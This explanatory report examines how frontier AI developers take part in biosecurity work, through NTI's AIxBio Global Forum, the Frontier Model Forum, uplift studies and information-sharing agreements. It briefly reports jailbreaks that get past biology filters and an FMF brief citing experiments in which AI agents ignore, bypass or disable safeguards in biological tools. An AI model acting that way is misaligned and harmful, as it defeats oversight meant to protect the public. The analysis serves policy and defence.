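# Frontier AI developers in multistakeholder biosecurity forums

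## Why AI developers were invited into biosecurity work

Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse or theft of biological agents, knowledge and tools. People often confuse it with biosafety, which concerns accidents. For decades, governments, laboratories and public health bodies did most biosecurity work. In the past few years, frontier AI developers have joined them. These are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their employees now take part in multistakeholder forums, which are standing groups where companies, officials, academics and non-profit bodies meet, usually without the power to bind anyone. Some of these groups and their documents use the label AIxBio for the overlap between AI and the life sciences.

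AI developers were invited into biosecurity work because AI may be changing the risk of a biological attack, and outsiders cannot measure or manage that change without the developers' help. Researchers still disagree about how large the change is, but it is much easier to show that outsiders need the developers.

### The treaty and the checks on synthetic DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main legal instrument against biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 26 March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer such weapons, and must prevent anyone on their territory from making or holding them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists 189 member states on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter by Filippa Lentzos for the Stockholm International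 Peace Research Institute, gives the number as 190 after two countries joined in 2025.

The BWC has no formal verification regime, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Review conferences have instead encouraged governments to take confidence-building measures, such as reporting on their relevant laboratories. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or request an investigation by the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the treaty does not restrict biodefence programmes. The same experiment can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, which would make compliance hard to check even with a formal regime. Efforts to strengthen the treaty, including those of a working group that had begun drafting text, were in procedural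 deadlock at the end of 2025.

Synthesis screening is a more practical barrier. Laboratories can order DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means that the supplier checks the order and the customer's identity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, so suppliers are well placed to prevent misuse. The federal screening framework in the United States is voluntary. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026 would replace it with legal requirements, and an open letter that June also called for mandatory screening.

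Screening commonly compares an order with known dangerous sequences. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), NTI's twice-yearly survey, reports analysts' concerns that AI design tools could produce harmful sequences that resemble none of the known ones.

### Two ways AI may change the risk

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) describes two ways AI could help someone cause harm with biology. It could lower barriers by giving a person with little expertise the knowledge and troubleshooting that once required a trained colleague. It could also raise the ceiling by letting a capable team design something more dangerous than nature or science without AI would produce. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry body through which leading developers coordinate on safety, used almost the same two phrases in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The similar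 wording is unsurprising because the two circles overlap, and an Anthropic employee, Anjali Gopal, signed the 2025 statement.

Computer-based tests give the clearest support for the worry about lower barriers. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But such a benchmark measures the model alone, and the person using it may get much less out of it. This is why there is interest in uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI help.

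Two such studies from February 2026 point in different directions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer. Some novices could use large language models (LLMs), while others had only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have.

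*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether LLMs help novices carry out biology tasks. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

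Only nine participants finished in all, so this result does not prove that LLMs don't help. It is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The LLM group did get further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no gain.

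The two studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, while Hong and colleagues scored finished work at the bench, which takes dexterity and practice. Participants in both groups of the Hong study named YouTube as their most helpful resource. LLMs could evidently close much of the gap in knowledge but left most of the gap in skill. Both teams used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, so this may no longer hold.

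For newer models, the public relies mainly on the companies' own assessments. Teran reports that Anthropic and OpenAI placed their April 2026 releases, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in equivalent risk tiers. Both companies judged that the models meaningfully help users with some technical background but do not provide expert-level assistance in developing novel catastrophic weapons.

The evidence on the ceiling of harm concerns biological AI models, which developers train on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing, and Teran found that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. She describes progress up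 to April 2026 as steady and incremental.

General-purpose and biological models are also starting to be used together, which combines the two routes to harm. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not have used them alone. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguard. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools were both risky and free for anyone to download.

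Experts still dispute much of this. Some think most novices would still fail to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials or carry out complex procedures. Others worry more about people who already have the expertise and would work faster with AI. Experiments that might settle the matter are hard to run because a realistic study of AI help with a weapon could itself break national security law or the BWC. Researchers therefore test harmless substitutes and disagree about how far the results apply to real weapons. Several experts Teran consulted raised the more basic problem that the field has produced many test results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, which leaves regulators unable to tell which scores are too high.

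### What the companies hold

Lentzos observes that biological arms control developed largely in a different technological era. The BWC's members could expect laboratories to have the relevant facts and states to have the relevant powers. With AI, a few private firms have much of both.

Most obviously, AI developers control the models. They decide who may test an unreleased model, and in what form. The form matters because capabilities and safeguards are evaluated separately. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs specified tasks, while a safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals and filters stop harmful assistance. To measure capability, Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with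 potential for misuse despite the safeguards. That figure relies on novices' own accounts, but it is a finding about safeguards that Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not have produced.

Developers also hold unpublished test results. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that they report their biological evaluations in varying detail and withhold some entirely as too sensitive. This is reasonable, because a full account of what a model does well might help someone who wants to misuse it. But it also means that an official outside the company may learn that a model caused concern without learning why. Even surveys by outsiders rely on the industry's knowledge. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* draw on interviews with roughly ten to twenty experts, some of them from companies, and on what firms choose to disclose.

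Developers can also see how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which users of its Claude models pursued research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

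The cases deserve some caution. Anthropic selected them as notable, withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's interpretation of the cases. Still, no treaty body or academic could have collected the material.

Finally, the companies control access to their models, and they have restricted it on thin evidence. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5-Thinking, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning in its own tests. By September 2026 Anthropic had written that its 2025 models were well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but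 that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is trusted access, in which vetted users get functions that the public does not. OpenAI already offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, on those terms.

In each of these decisions, the company set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called this an uncomfortable position in ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. He said society expects the firms to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic or deliberative oversight. His objection is also a reason to include the companies in forums with outsiders, although a forum that cannot bind anyone answers only a small part of it.

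A single company's restrictions also have limited reach. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operator of a service that resold access to Claude returned within days of a ban, then altered the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Companies have no control over downloadable biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers cannot monitor the wider collection of such tools, and concludes that no single entity can manage the risks alone. As an industry body, it has an obvious interest in a conclusion that gives its members a role in these discussions, but the facts support it. Governments hold classified information about state weapons programmes and have the authority to make rules, and DNA suppliers see the orders, but neither can see what happens inside a developer's systems.

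### Four settings for the companies' participation

The companies meet the rest of the biosecurity world in four settings, which differ in who sets the agenda and who else can hear.

- In convened expert forums, a non-profit or academic host invites individuals from many sectors to discuss risks and recommend safeguards; NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, for example, lists a Google DeepMind employee among its members.
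- In industry bodies, chiefly the FMF, developers compare methods and agree positions among themselves, with outside experts contributing by invitation.
- In treaty meetings, above all those of the BWC, states negotiate and decide, and companies can inform the discussion but have no vote.
- In bilateral work, a company deals directly with one government's specialists, as OpenAI has done with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

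## How the AIxBio Global Forum works and what companies do in it

### From a recommendation to a standing group

The AIxBio Global Forum began as the first recommendation in an NTI report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023). The report proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers from industry and academia would meet biosecurity experts from governments and civil society. Members would share good practice on guardrails, the technical and procedural controls that make an AI model harder to misuse. They would also look out for new risks and try to establish global norms.

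AI companies were involved before the forum existed. The report names 27 participants, four of whom worked for frontier developers: two at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Google DeepMind staff also commented on the draft. The companies could argue their case, but they did not control the text because the authors wrote the recommendations alone.

In the interviews, a few experts also raised an early version of the worry about regulatory capture, where rules come to favour the firms they should constrain. They told Carter and colleagues that government requirements for guardrails might serve the commercial interests of the larger language model developers. Academics and small companies, which build many of the specialised biological tools, would probably find such requirements a burden.

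NTI spent the first half of 2024 working out what the Forum should be. It held a scoping meeting on 11 January with specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy (NTI, 2024). The Forum, then called the International AI-Bio Forum, held its first meeting online on 10 and 11 April. NTI reported more than 25 participants, including people from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people from multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. One participant remarked that the benefits of AI will take investment but "the risks will come for free". Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to have a part in the work.

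The April meeting dealt with the Forum's scope, structure and first priorities, so the developers had a say in its remit before it was settled. NTI's published aims in January included best practices for evaluating the biosecurity risks of AI models. NTI revised them after feedback from the meeting, and the April version referred more loosely to tools and practices that protect beneficial uses of AI while guarding against the risks. NTI also replaced the aim of working toward global norms with a stronger commitment to promote national and global governance mechanisms. A company hoping to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that, which is some evidence against attributing the looser wording to the developers. Evaluations were back on the agenda by the autumn.

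According to NTI, more than 25 experts met in Cambridge, England, in June 2024 and discussed a white paper on the Forum's structure. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (July 2024) compares seven existing organisations. It recommends that the Forum start out like two of them: the World Economic Forum and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a foundation that NTI incubated to strengthen DNA synthesis screening. NTI took the idea that industry and the public sector should both have a place in the governance structure from the World Economic Forum.

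The white paper leaves the Forum's long-term structure open. The Forum could remain independent, join an existing AI initiative, or move into a UN agency similar to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO has 193 member countries and great authority, but it takes an average of two years to produce a standard. NTI thought that was too slow for AI and also doubted that governments would agree on a new UN body.

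NTI hoped to turn the Forum into an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years, or by mid-2027 at the latest. In September 2026 NTI was still convening the working groups itself. The Forum's project page lists no governing board, so it is unclear whether industry ever got its place in the Forum's governance.

### How the Forum produces a document

NTI convenes the Forum's members, and technical working groups then develop material on particular subjects. According to the white paper, these groups are for people with the interest and ability to contribute. The full Forum discusses their output and can then issue statements and recommendations for national and global policy. NTI argues that this gives them "the full weight of international consideration", but governments do not have to follow them.

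NTI's staff and consultants seem to do most of the writing. For the *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI reviews the literature and consults experts, then shows draft findings to the Forum's working group on horizon scanning, whose members comment and point out gaps. Each time, NTI invites earlier experts back and adds new ones, so a company employee who contributes once may well contribute again.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI counts among the products of the Forum's working groups, was developed in a similar way. Carter and Butchello held six interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access to biological resources or considered doing so, then interviewed 15 more people about an initial version. They circulated a full draft before an online workshop on 24 September 2025. They wrote the final text alone and note that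 it does not necessarily represent the participants' views. Participants in a project like this mostly comment on someone else's draft.

The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Developers can release a tool at the lowest level to everyone, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At the other three levels, users must first show that they are legitimate. The checks can be lighter if the developer keeps the tool on its own servers, where it can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Developers cannot recall a complete model once it is public.

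Carter and Butchello name 30 contributors, none of them from a frontier developer, but more than 30 people contributed, so the list may be incomplete. A developer can evidently influence a framework by example without sending anyone to the workshop, since the paper cites Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, as one of several precedents. Anyone can use a version of the model through the company's interface, and users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can also download the weights.

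### What the working groups recommended

The Forum's first two working groups met online, one on 25 September 2024 and the other on 17 October. Teran, writing for NTI, reports that together they drew more than 50 experts, including people from "major AI companies", which she does not name.

The September group discussed biodesign tools, NTI's usual term for biological AI models used in design. Two recommendations came out of it.

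- Tools should record metadata, which here means information about how a user produced a design. A DNA supplier could then judge an order partly by what the customer seemed to be doing. A project to develop a standard was already under way.
- Developers should screen what goes into these tools and what comes out. The group also wanted research on how to recognise harm from a protein's structure or predicted function, and not only from its similarity to known sequences.

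The October group had a wider brief, covering horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Its members wanted better ways to spot technical advances that might change the risk, and a clear high-level account of the dangers for people outside the field. They also called for robust, standardised evaluations of AI models, especially those by third parties. The published summary includes this last request, whether or not the companies' representatives objected to it. Of the group's requests, it bears most directly on the frontier developers, because it would give outsiders a larger part in judging their models.

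Most of these proposals led to further work. NTI now publishes the *Horizon Scans*, and the July 2025 statement is roughly the high-level account the October group wanted. A newer working group on evaluation practice took up standards in summer 2026. NTI has also developed a method for screening the inputs to protein design tools. With the company Lattice Automation, it built a prototype that records how someone generated or modified a sequence, signs the record with a cryptographic key and sends it with the sequence.

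NTI wants such a record because DNA screening still misses some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After a joint effort to patch them, the screening tools caught 72% of these variants on average and 97% of those most likely to still work. Information about a sequence's origin might help catch the rest.

Much of the Forum's practical output therefore concerns biological AI models. Google DeepMind makes some of these, but many come from universities and small firms. This emphasis makes sense because so few biological tools have any safeguards, but it also lets a frontier developer support much of the Forum's work while giving up little itself.

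The managed-access framework shows how unevenly costs can fall on developers. Two small organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies worried about legal fees, along with staff time or hosting costs. Two American national laboratories reported no significant problem with resources, and a company like Google DeepMind already has the servers and lawyers. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide cheap or free computing to developers who follow the rules, which would help with some of these costs.

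### Who appears on the lists

NTI's project page lists 19 of the Forum's more than 25 members, and its PDF of the July 2025 statement lists 40 signatories. The table groups the people on both lists by the affiliation printed beside their names. A few classifications are debatable. For example, Yoshua Bengio gives both a university and non-profit bodies as affiliations, and the table counts him under universities.

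| Affiliation | Listed members | Signatories, July 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-profit bodies and think tanks | 7 | 15 |
| Universities | 5 | 14 |
| Consultancies | 1 | 3 |
| Government agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Former office-holders | 0 | 2 |
| Philanthropic funders | 1 | 1 |
| DNA synthesis companies | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier AI developers | 1 | 1 |
| None shown, or personal capacity | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **40** |

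Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind is the only frontier developer employee on the forum's member list, and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only one among the statement's signatories. Nobody from OpenAI or a Chinese AI developer appears on either list, although China is otherwise well represented, through Tianjin and Tsinghua universities and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

The Forum also has few members from government. NTI describes it as a group of policymakers and technical experts, but only one listed member works for a public agency, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research. The five university members work in Singapore, Jordan, India, Nigeria and China, which fits the Forum's stated wish to include countries that do not build the most advanced models.

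Six of the Forum's 19 listed members did not sign the statement, including Griffin and Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND. Griffin's absence is therefore not unusual, and does not by itself suggest that Google DeepMind refused to sign. Of the 40 signatures NTI gathered, 27 came from people who are not listed members.

By July 2026, the web version of the AIxBio Global Forum's statement had 43 signatories, with only three additions, Sigrid Bratlie of Langsikt, Santanu Dasgupta of 4NBIO and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Still no one from Google DeepMind or OpenAI had signed, even though NTI invites further signatures by email.

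### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is mostly about risk. Besides warning that AI could make biological harm easier to cause and more severe, the AIxBio Global Forum says it could weaken existing defences by helping someone evade disease surveillance, resist medical treatments or get past synthesis screening. The signatories thought that, without sufficient guardrails, AI might make it feasible within the next few years to design pathogens worse than those in nature, though they called the timeline uncertain.

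The demands are much vaguer. The signatories call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance mechanisms and technical guardrails. They do not ask AI developers to run a particular test, publish a result or delay a release. Gopal could sign without committing Anthropic to anything, and the small print states that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement".

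NTI's announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, contained more specific proposals, but these were NTI's own. NTI asked governments and private funders to pay for developing guardrails, and life science funders to consider biosafety and biosecurity in their decisions. It also asked governments to promote good practices, as they emerged, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

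None of these proposals includes a direct request to the frontier developers. In 2023, however, Carter and colleagues had asked AI developers to evaluate models before release, give users a way to report hazards, build in technical safeguards and control access.

The presence of companies may have softened the message, but there are more ordinary explanations. A short text that 40 people from many countries can all sign is likely to be general. By July 2025 the leading developers were already doing much of what was recommended in the 2023 report, so there was less reason to repeat it. NTI still mentioned regulation, which could bind the companies far more tightly than a request.

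NTI then presented the statement to governments at a side event during a BWC working group meeting in Geneva. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) lists no speaker from a frontier developer at that event.

### How much influence the names can show

NTI publicly names only the members who wished to highlight their participation. The forum has more than 25 members, so at least seven are unnamed, and some of them could work for Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if the total is 26 and all seven work for frontier developers, the developers would hold eight of the 26 places. They are therefore very probably a minority, although the balance in any one working group could differ.

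A minority can still be influential, but outsiders cannot tell who suggested an idea or who talked the others out of one, because NTI does not publish minutes and its summaries do not attribute proposals to companies. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. According to the 2024 white paper, details of guardrails could help someone trying to get around them, and companies may consider those details their intellectual property. Developers might therefore hold back the information that makes them worth inviting, especially to protect their intellectual property.

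The companies' influence probably comes mainly from the Forum's dependence on their consent. The Forum cannot compel anyone, so a guardrail for general-purpose models will do little unless the developers adopt it. The white paper calls industry support vital and asks the working groups for solutions with a realistic chance of adoption. This is sensible, but it means that other members may drop a proposal because they expect a company to refuse it, even if the company never argues against it. Nothing NTI has published shows that this has happened, and a list of participants would not reveal it.

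Participants other than the companies also have an interest. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, paid for the managed-access framework. Its employee Claire Qureshi contributed to that project, is a listed member of the Forum and signed the statement. Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote the 2023 report that proposed the Forum, has since done all three as well. NTI and a small group of people close to it choose the participants and write most of the drafts, so their influence over the Forum's output is more visible than any AI company's.

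There is even less evidence that the Forum influenced the companies. NTI's accounts of the meetings and the statement do not identify any AI company that changed a model, a test or a release decision because of the Forum. The developers tightened their safeguards in 2025, while the Forum was active, but Anthropic attributed its decision on Claude Opus 4 to its own capability threshold. Google DeepMind's practice with AlphaFold 3 predated the framework that cited it.

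The Forum may still have had effects that nobody recorded. For instance, an employee might learn more at a meeting about what DNA suppliers need and change an internal test as a result. To show that the Forum made a difference, a company would have to cite the Forum's work as the reason for a change, or at least adopt a practice that the Forum had proposed first. Such a change may soon be easier to spot, because the group on evaluation practice plans to publish voluntary reporting conventions that anyone could compare with the developers' test reports.

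## How the developers coordinate among themselves

An AI developer may know things about biological misuse that are too sensitive to share in a multistakeholder forum, but it may be willing to share them with other developers, who face the same misuse and already understand the models. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the FMF still had those six members in June 2026.

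### Who runs the FMF and who may join

The FMF is a non-profit of the kind that American tax law reserves for business associations. Its member firms fund it through fees, according to its *Our mission* page, and a board of their representatives oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, four of them with job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Nobody from a government, a university or a biosecurity non-profit sits on the board, so outsiders can advise the FMF but have no vote. The FMF is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

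The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a policy against lobbying, though it does talk to governments. Its *Publications* page lists five comments to the American government between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. In June 2026 its director, Chris Meserole, testified before a congressional subcommittee. He promised not to advocate specific policy measures (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He then asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and urged policymakers to improve existing information channels instead of creating new ones. This may be good advice, but the FMF has an interest in it because it runs one of those channels.

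The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) lists its conditions for joining on its *Membership* page. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and commit to funding the FMF's work for at least three years. The FMF counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company does not need the best model in the world to join.

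These conditions give the members some reason to trust one another, but they exclude two groups that matter for biosecurity. Universities and small firms that build only specialised biological tools do not qualify because they have no general-purpose model. Developers with weak safeguards would presumably fail the safety conditions, and a banned user is likely to try their models next, as the reseller that Anthropic banned did.

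### What the AI-Bio workstream produces

In the FMF's AI-Bio workstream, specialists from the member firms meet outside experts to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. The FMF usually calls the subject "biosafety", although it mostly means deliberate misuse. It publishes the results as short, non-binding issue briefs. The first three, published between December 2024 and May 2025, cover how to classify evaluations, how to report their results, and when a model's biological abilities warrant stronger safeguards. The brief on reporting sorts test information into what companies should publish, what they should disclose only to trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves.

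A fourth brief, on ways to reduce misuse, followed in July 2025. The FMF then published nothing specifically about biology for almost a year, while its members released several generations of models. The FMF's *AI-Bio Workstream* page warns that publications on the subject can themselves be hazardous, and says that domain experts review everything before it appears. Some of the work had also moved into a private channel, so the gap in publications doesn't mean that the work stopped.

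The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools is a good example of the style. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. It concludes that developers need controls at several levels, including the model, the software that runs the agent and the tool itself, and recommends that they monitor the whole sequence of an agent's actions because each request may look harmless on its own. This is useful technical advice, but the Forum asks little of anyone. It says that some developers "may be well-positioned" to run the evaluations and that they may "consider" giving defensive users access first.

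### What the members tell one another

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers. The FMF had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and the legal protections it would need. Before the agreement, the FMF had also tried a simpler approach, such as helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several ways of defeating its safeguards.

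- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

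The developers coordinate on biology mainly by sharing information about vulnerabilities and capabilities. For example, if Anthropic's staff found that a certain way of wording biology questions got past their filters, they could tell OpenAI's staff, who could then check whether it worked on OpenAI's models too.

The FMF describes a threat as something that people do to a model. The category therefore might not include a customer with an ordinary account who asks for help with a pathogen, although it would include any trick the customer used to get around a refusal. The five cases of suspected biological misuse that Anthropic published in 2026 may therefore fall partly outside the agreement.

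The agreement also limits what members can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as designing evaluations, improving safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap. A company that hears about a rival's new biological capability may write a test for it, but may not use the information to catch up. Without these limits, the companies' lawyers would probably have objected to the whole agreement, because the members compete with each other and antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree in private.

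By February 2026 the members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF had also used the agreement to develop material about dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The material covers cyber and biological risks and includes datasets for testing models and guidance on what they should output. The FMF hoped to say more about it later in the year, but nothing on its list of publications up to the end of July clearly matches the description.

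In May the FMF added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It has not said how many exchanges took place, given an example involving biology or named a company that made changes as a result. The claim is plausible, since busy safety teams have little reason to keep up an exchange that teaches them nothing. But outsiders cannot verify it, and they cannot tell whether the companies share their most worrying findings or only those they don't mind a competitor knowing.

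### Is a closed channel a good idea?

The FMF argues for secrecy mainly because it expects companies to be more candid under it. It says information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants information sharing to be separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event, usually because the law requires it. The FMF argues that if joining an exchange could trigger a duty to report, companies would "rationally limit what they share".

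Speed and confidentiality matter too. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on several, and only a few engineers at the companies concerned can fix it. NTI's forum circulates drafts and gathers comments over months, which would be far too slow. A working jailbreak for biology questions is also dangerous, so as few people as possible should see it.

For jailbreaks, I would expect most biosecurity experts to accept this.

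The argument is much weaker for capabilities of concern. If a new model turns out to be good at helping with pathogens, engineers at a rival company can do little about it. Governments and DNA suppliers could do more, but the agreement doesn't include them.

The FMF's founding mandate in 2023 was to set up channels among companies, governments and other stakeholders. Nearly three years later, it was still exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government, but through these an official hears from only one company at a time, and most of the world's governments have no such channels. Only the FMF's members can compare what all six have chosen to share.

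AI developers outside the FMF are also left out. One of them may have the same flaw in its model and not hear of it until someone publishes or exploits it, and an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. The FMF recognises the problem and in February 2026 planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May.

The FMF could be more open without letting everyone into the channel, which would destroy the candour that makes it useful. It could publish figures that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how many warnings the members exchanged each year, what share concerned biology and how quickly the recipients acted.

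### The research the industry has paid for

The companies have also funded research that outsiders can use. Most of the money has come through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. Its backers are the FMF's four founding companies and several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. Both rounds included biosecurity research.

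At first the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the FMF took over. The FMF, which the companies oversee, now manages grants for testing their own models. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although the best-known result so far was not flattering to the industry.

That result came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with a grant from the fund. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of which a researcher would normally take to an experienced colleague. The questions combine text with images, including original photographs and microscope images. SecureBio had experts validate the test and has made it available to companies' safety teams, regulators, and academics who work on AI and biology.

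OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on this test in 2025. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. A result that high also leaves little room to measure further progress by comparing models with experts.

The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to develop a similar resource for bacteria, with about 1,000 prompts that cover the stages of a possible attack. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, said that Nemesys would release the prompts only after a review of whether they were themselves dangerous.

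The same update announced that the FMF and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio would jointly finance a laboratory study of what people can do with a model's help. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. The FMF did not name the board's members or explain who would appoint them.

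The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 fits this description and is almost certainly the same study, although its participants used models from three companies instead of one. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it, but so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people with AI and five without it had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

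The three companies whose models the novices used all belong to the FMF, so they helped pay for a test of their own products. There is no sign that the funders bent the findings of this study or of the Virology Capabilities Test, though the reassuring headline result of this one could suit them. Hong and colleagues published that result along with signs that AI helped with intermediate steps, and the results of the Virology Capabilities Test were alarming.

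### The plan for a standards body

The FMF can recommend practices but cannot make a company follow them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in an essay called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". The body would test the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Hassabis wanted the United States to set it up. Technical experts would staff it and the industry would fund it, under government oversight (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*).

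His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join.

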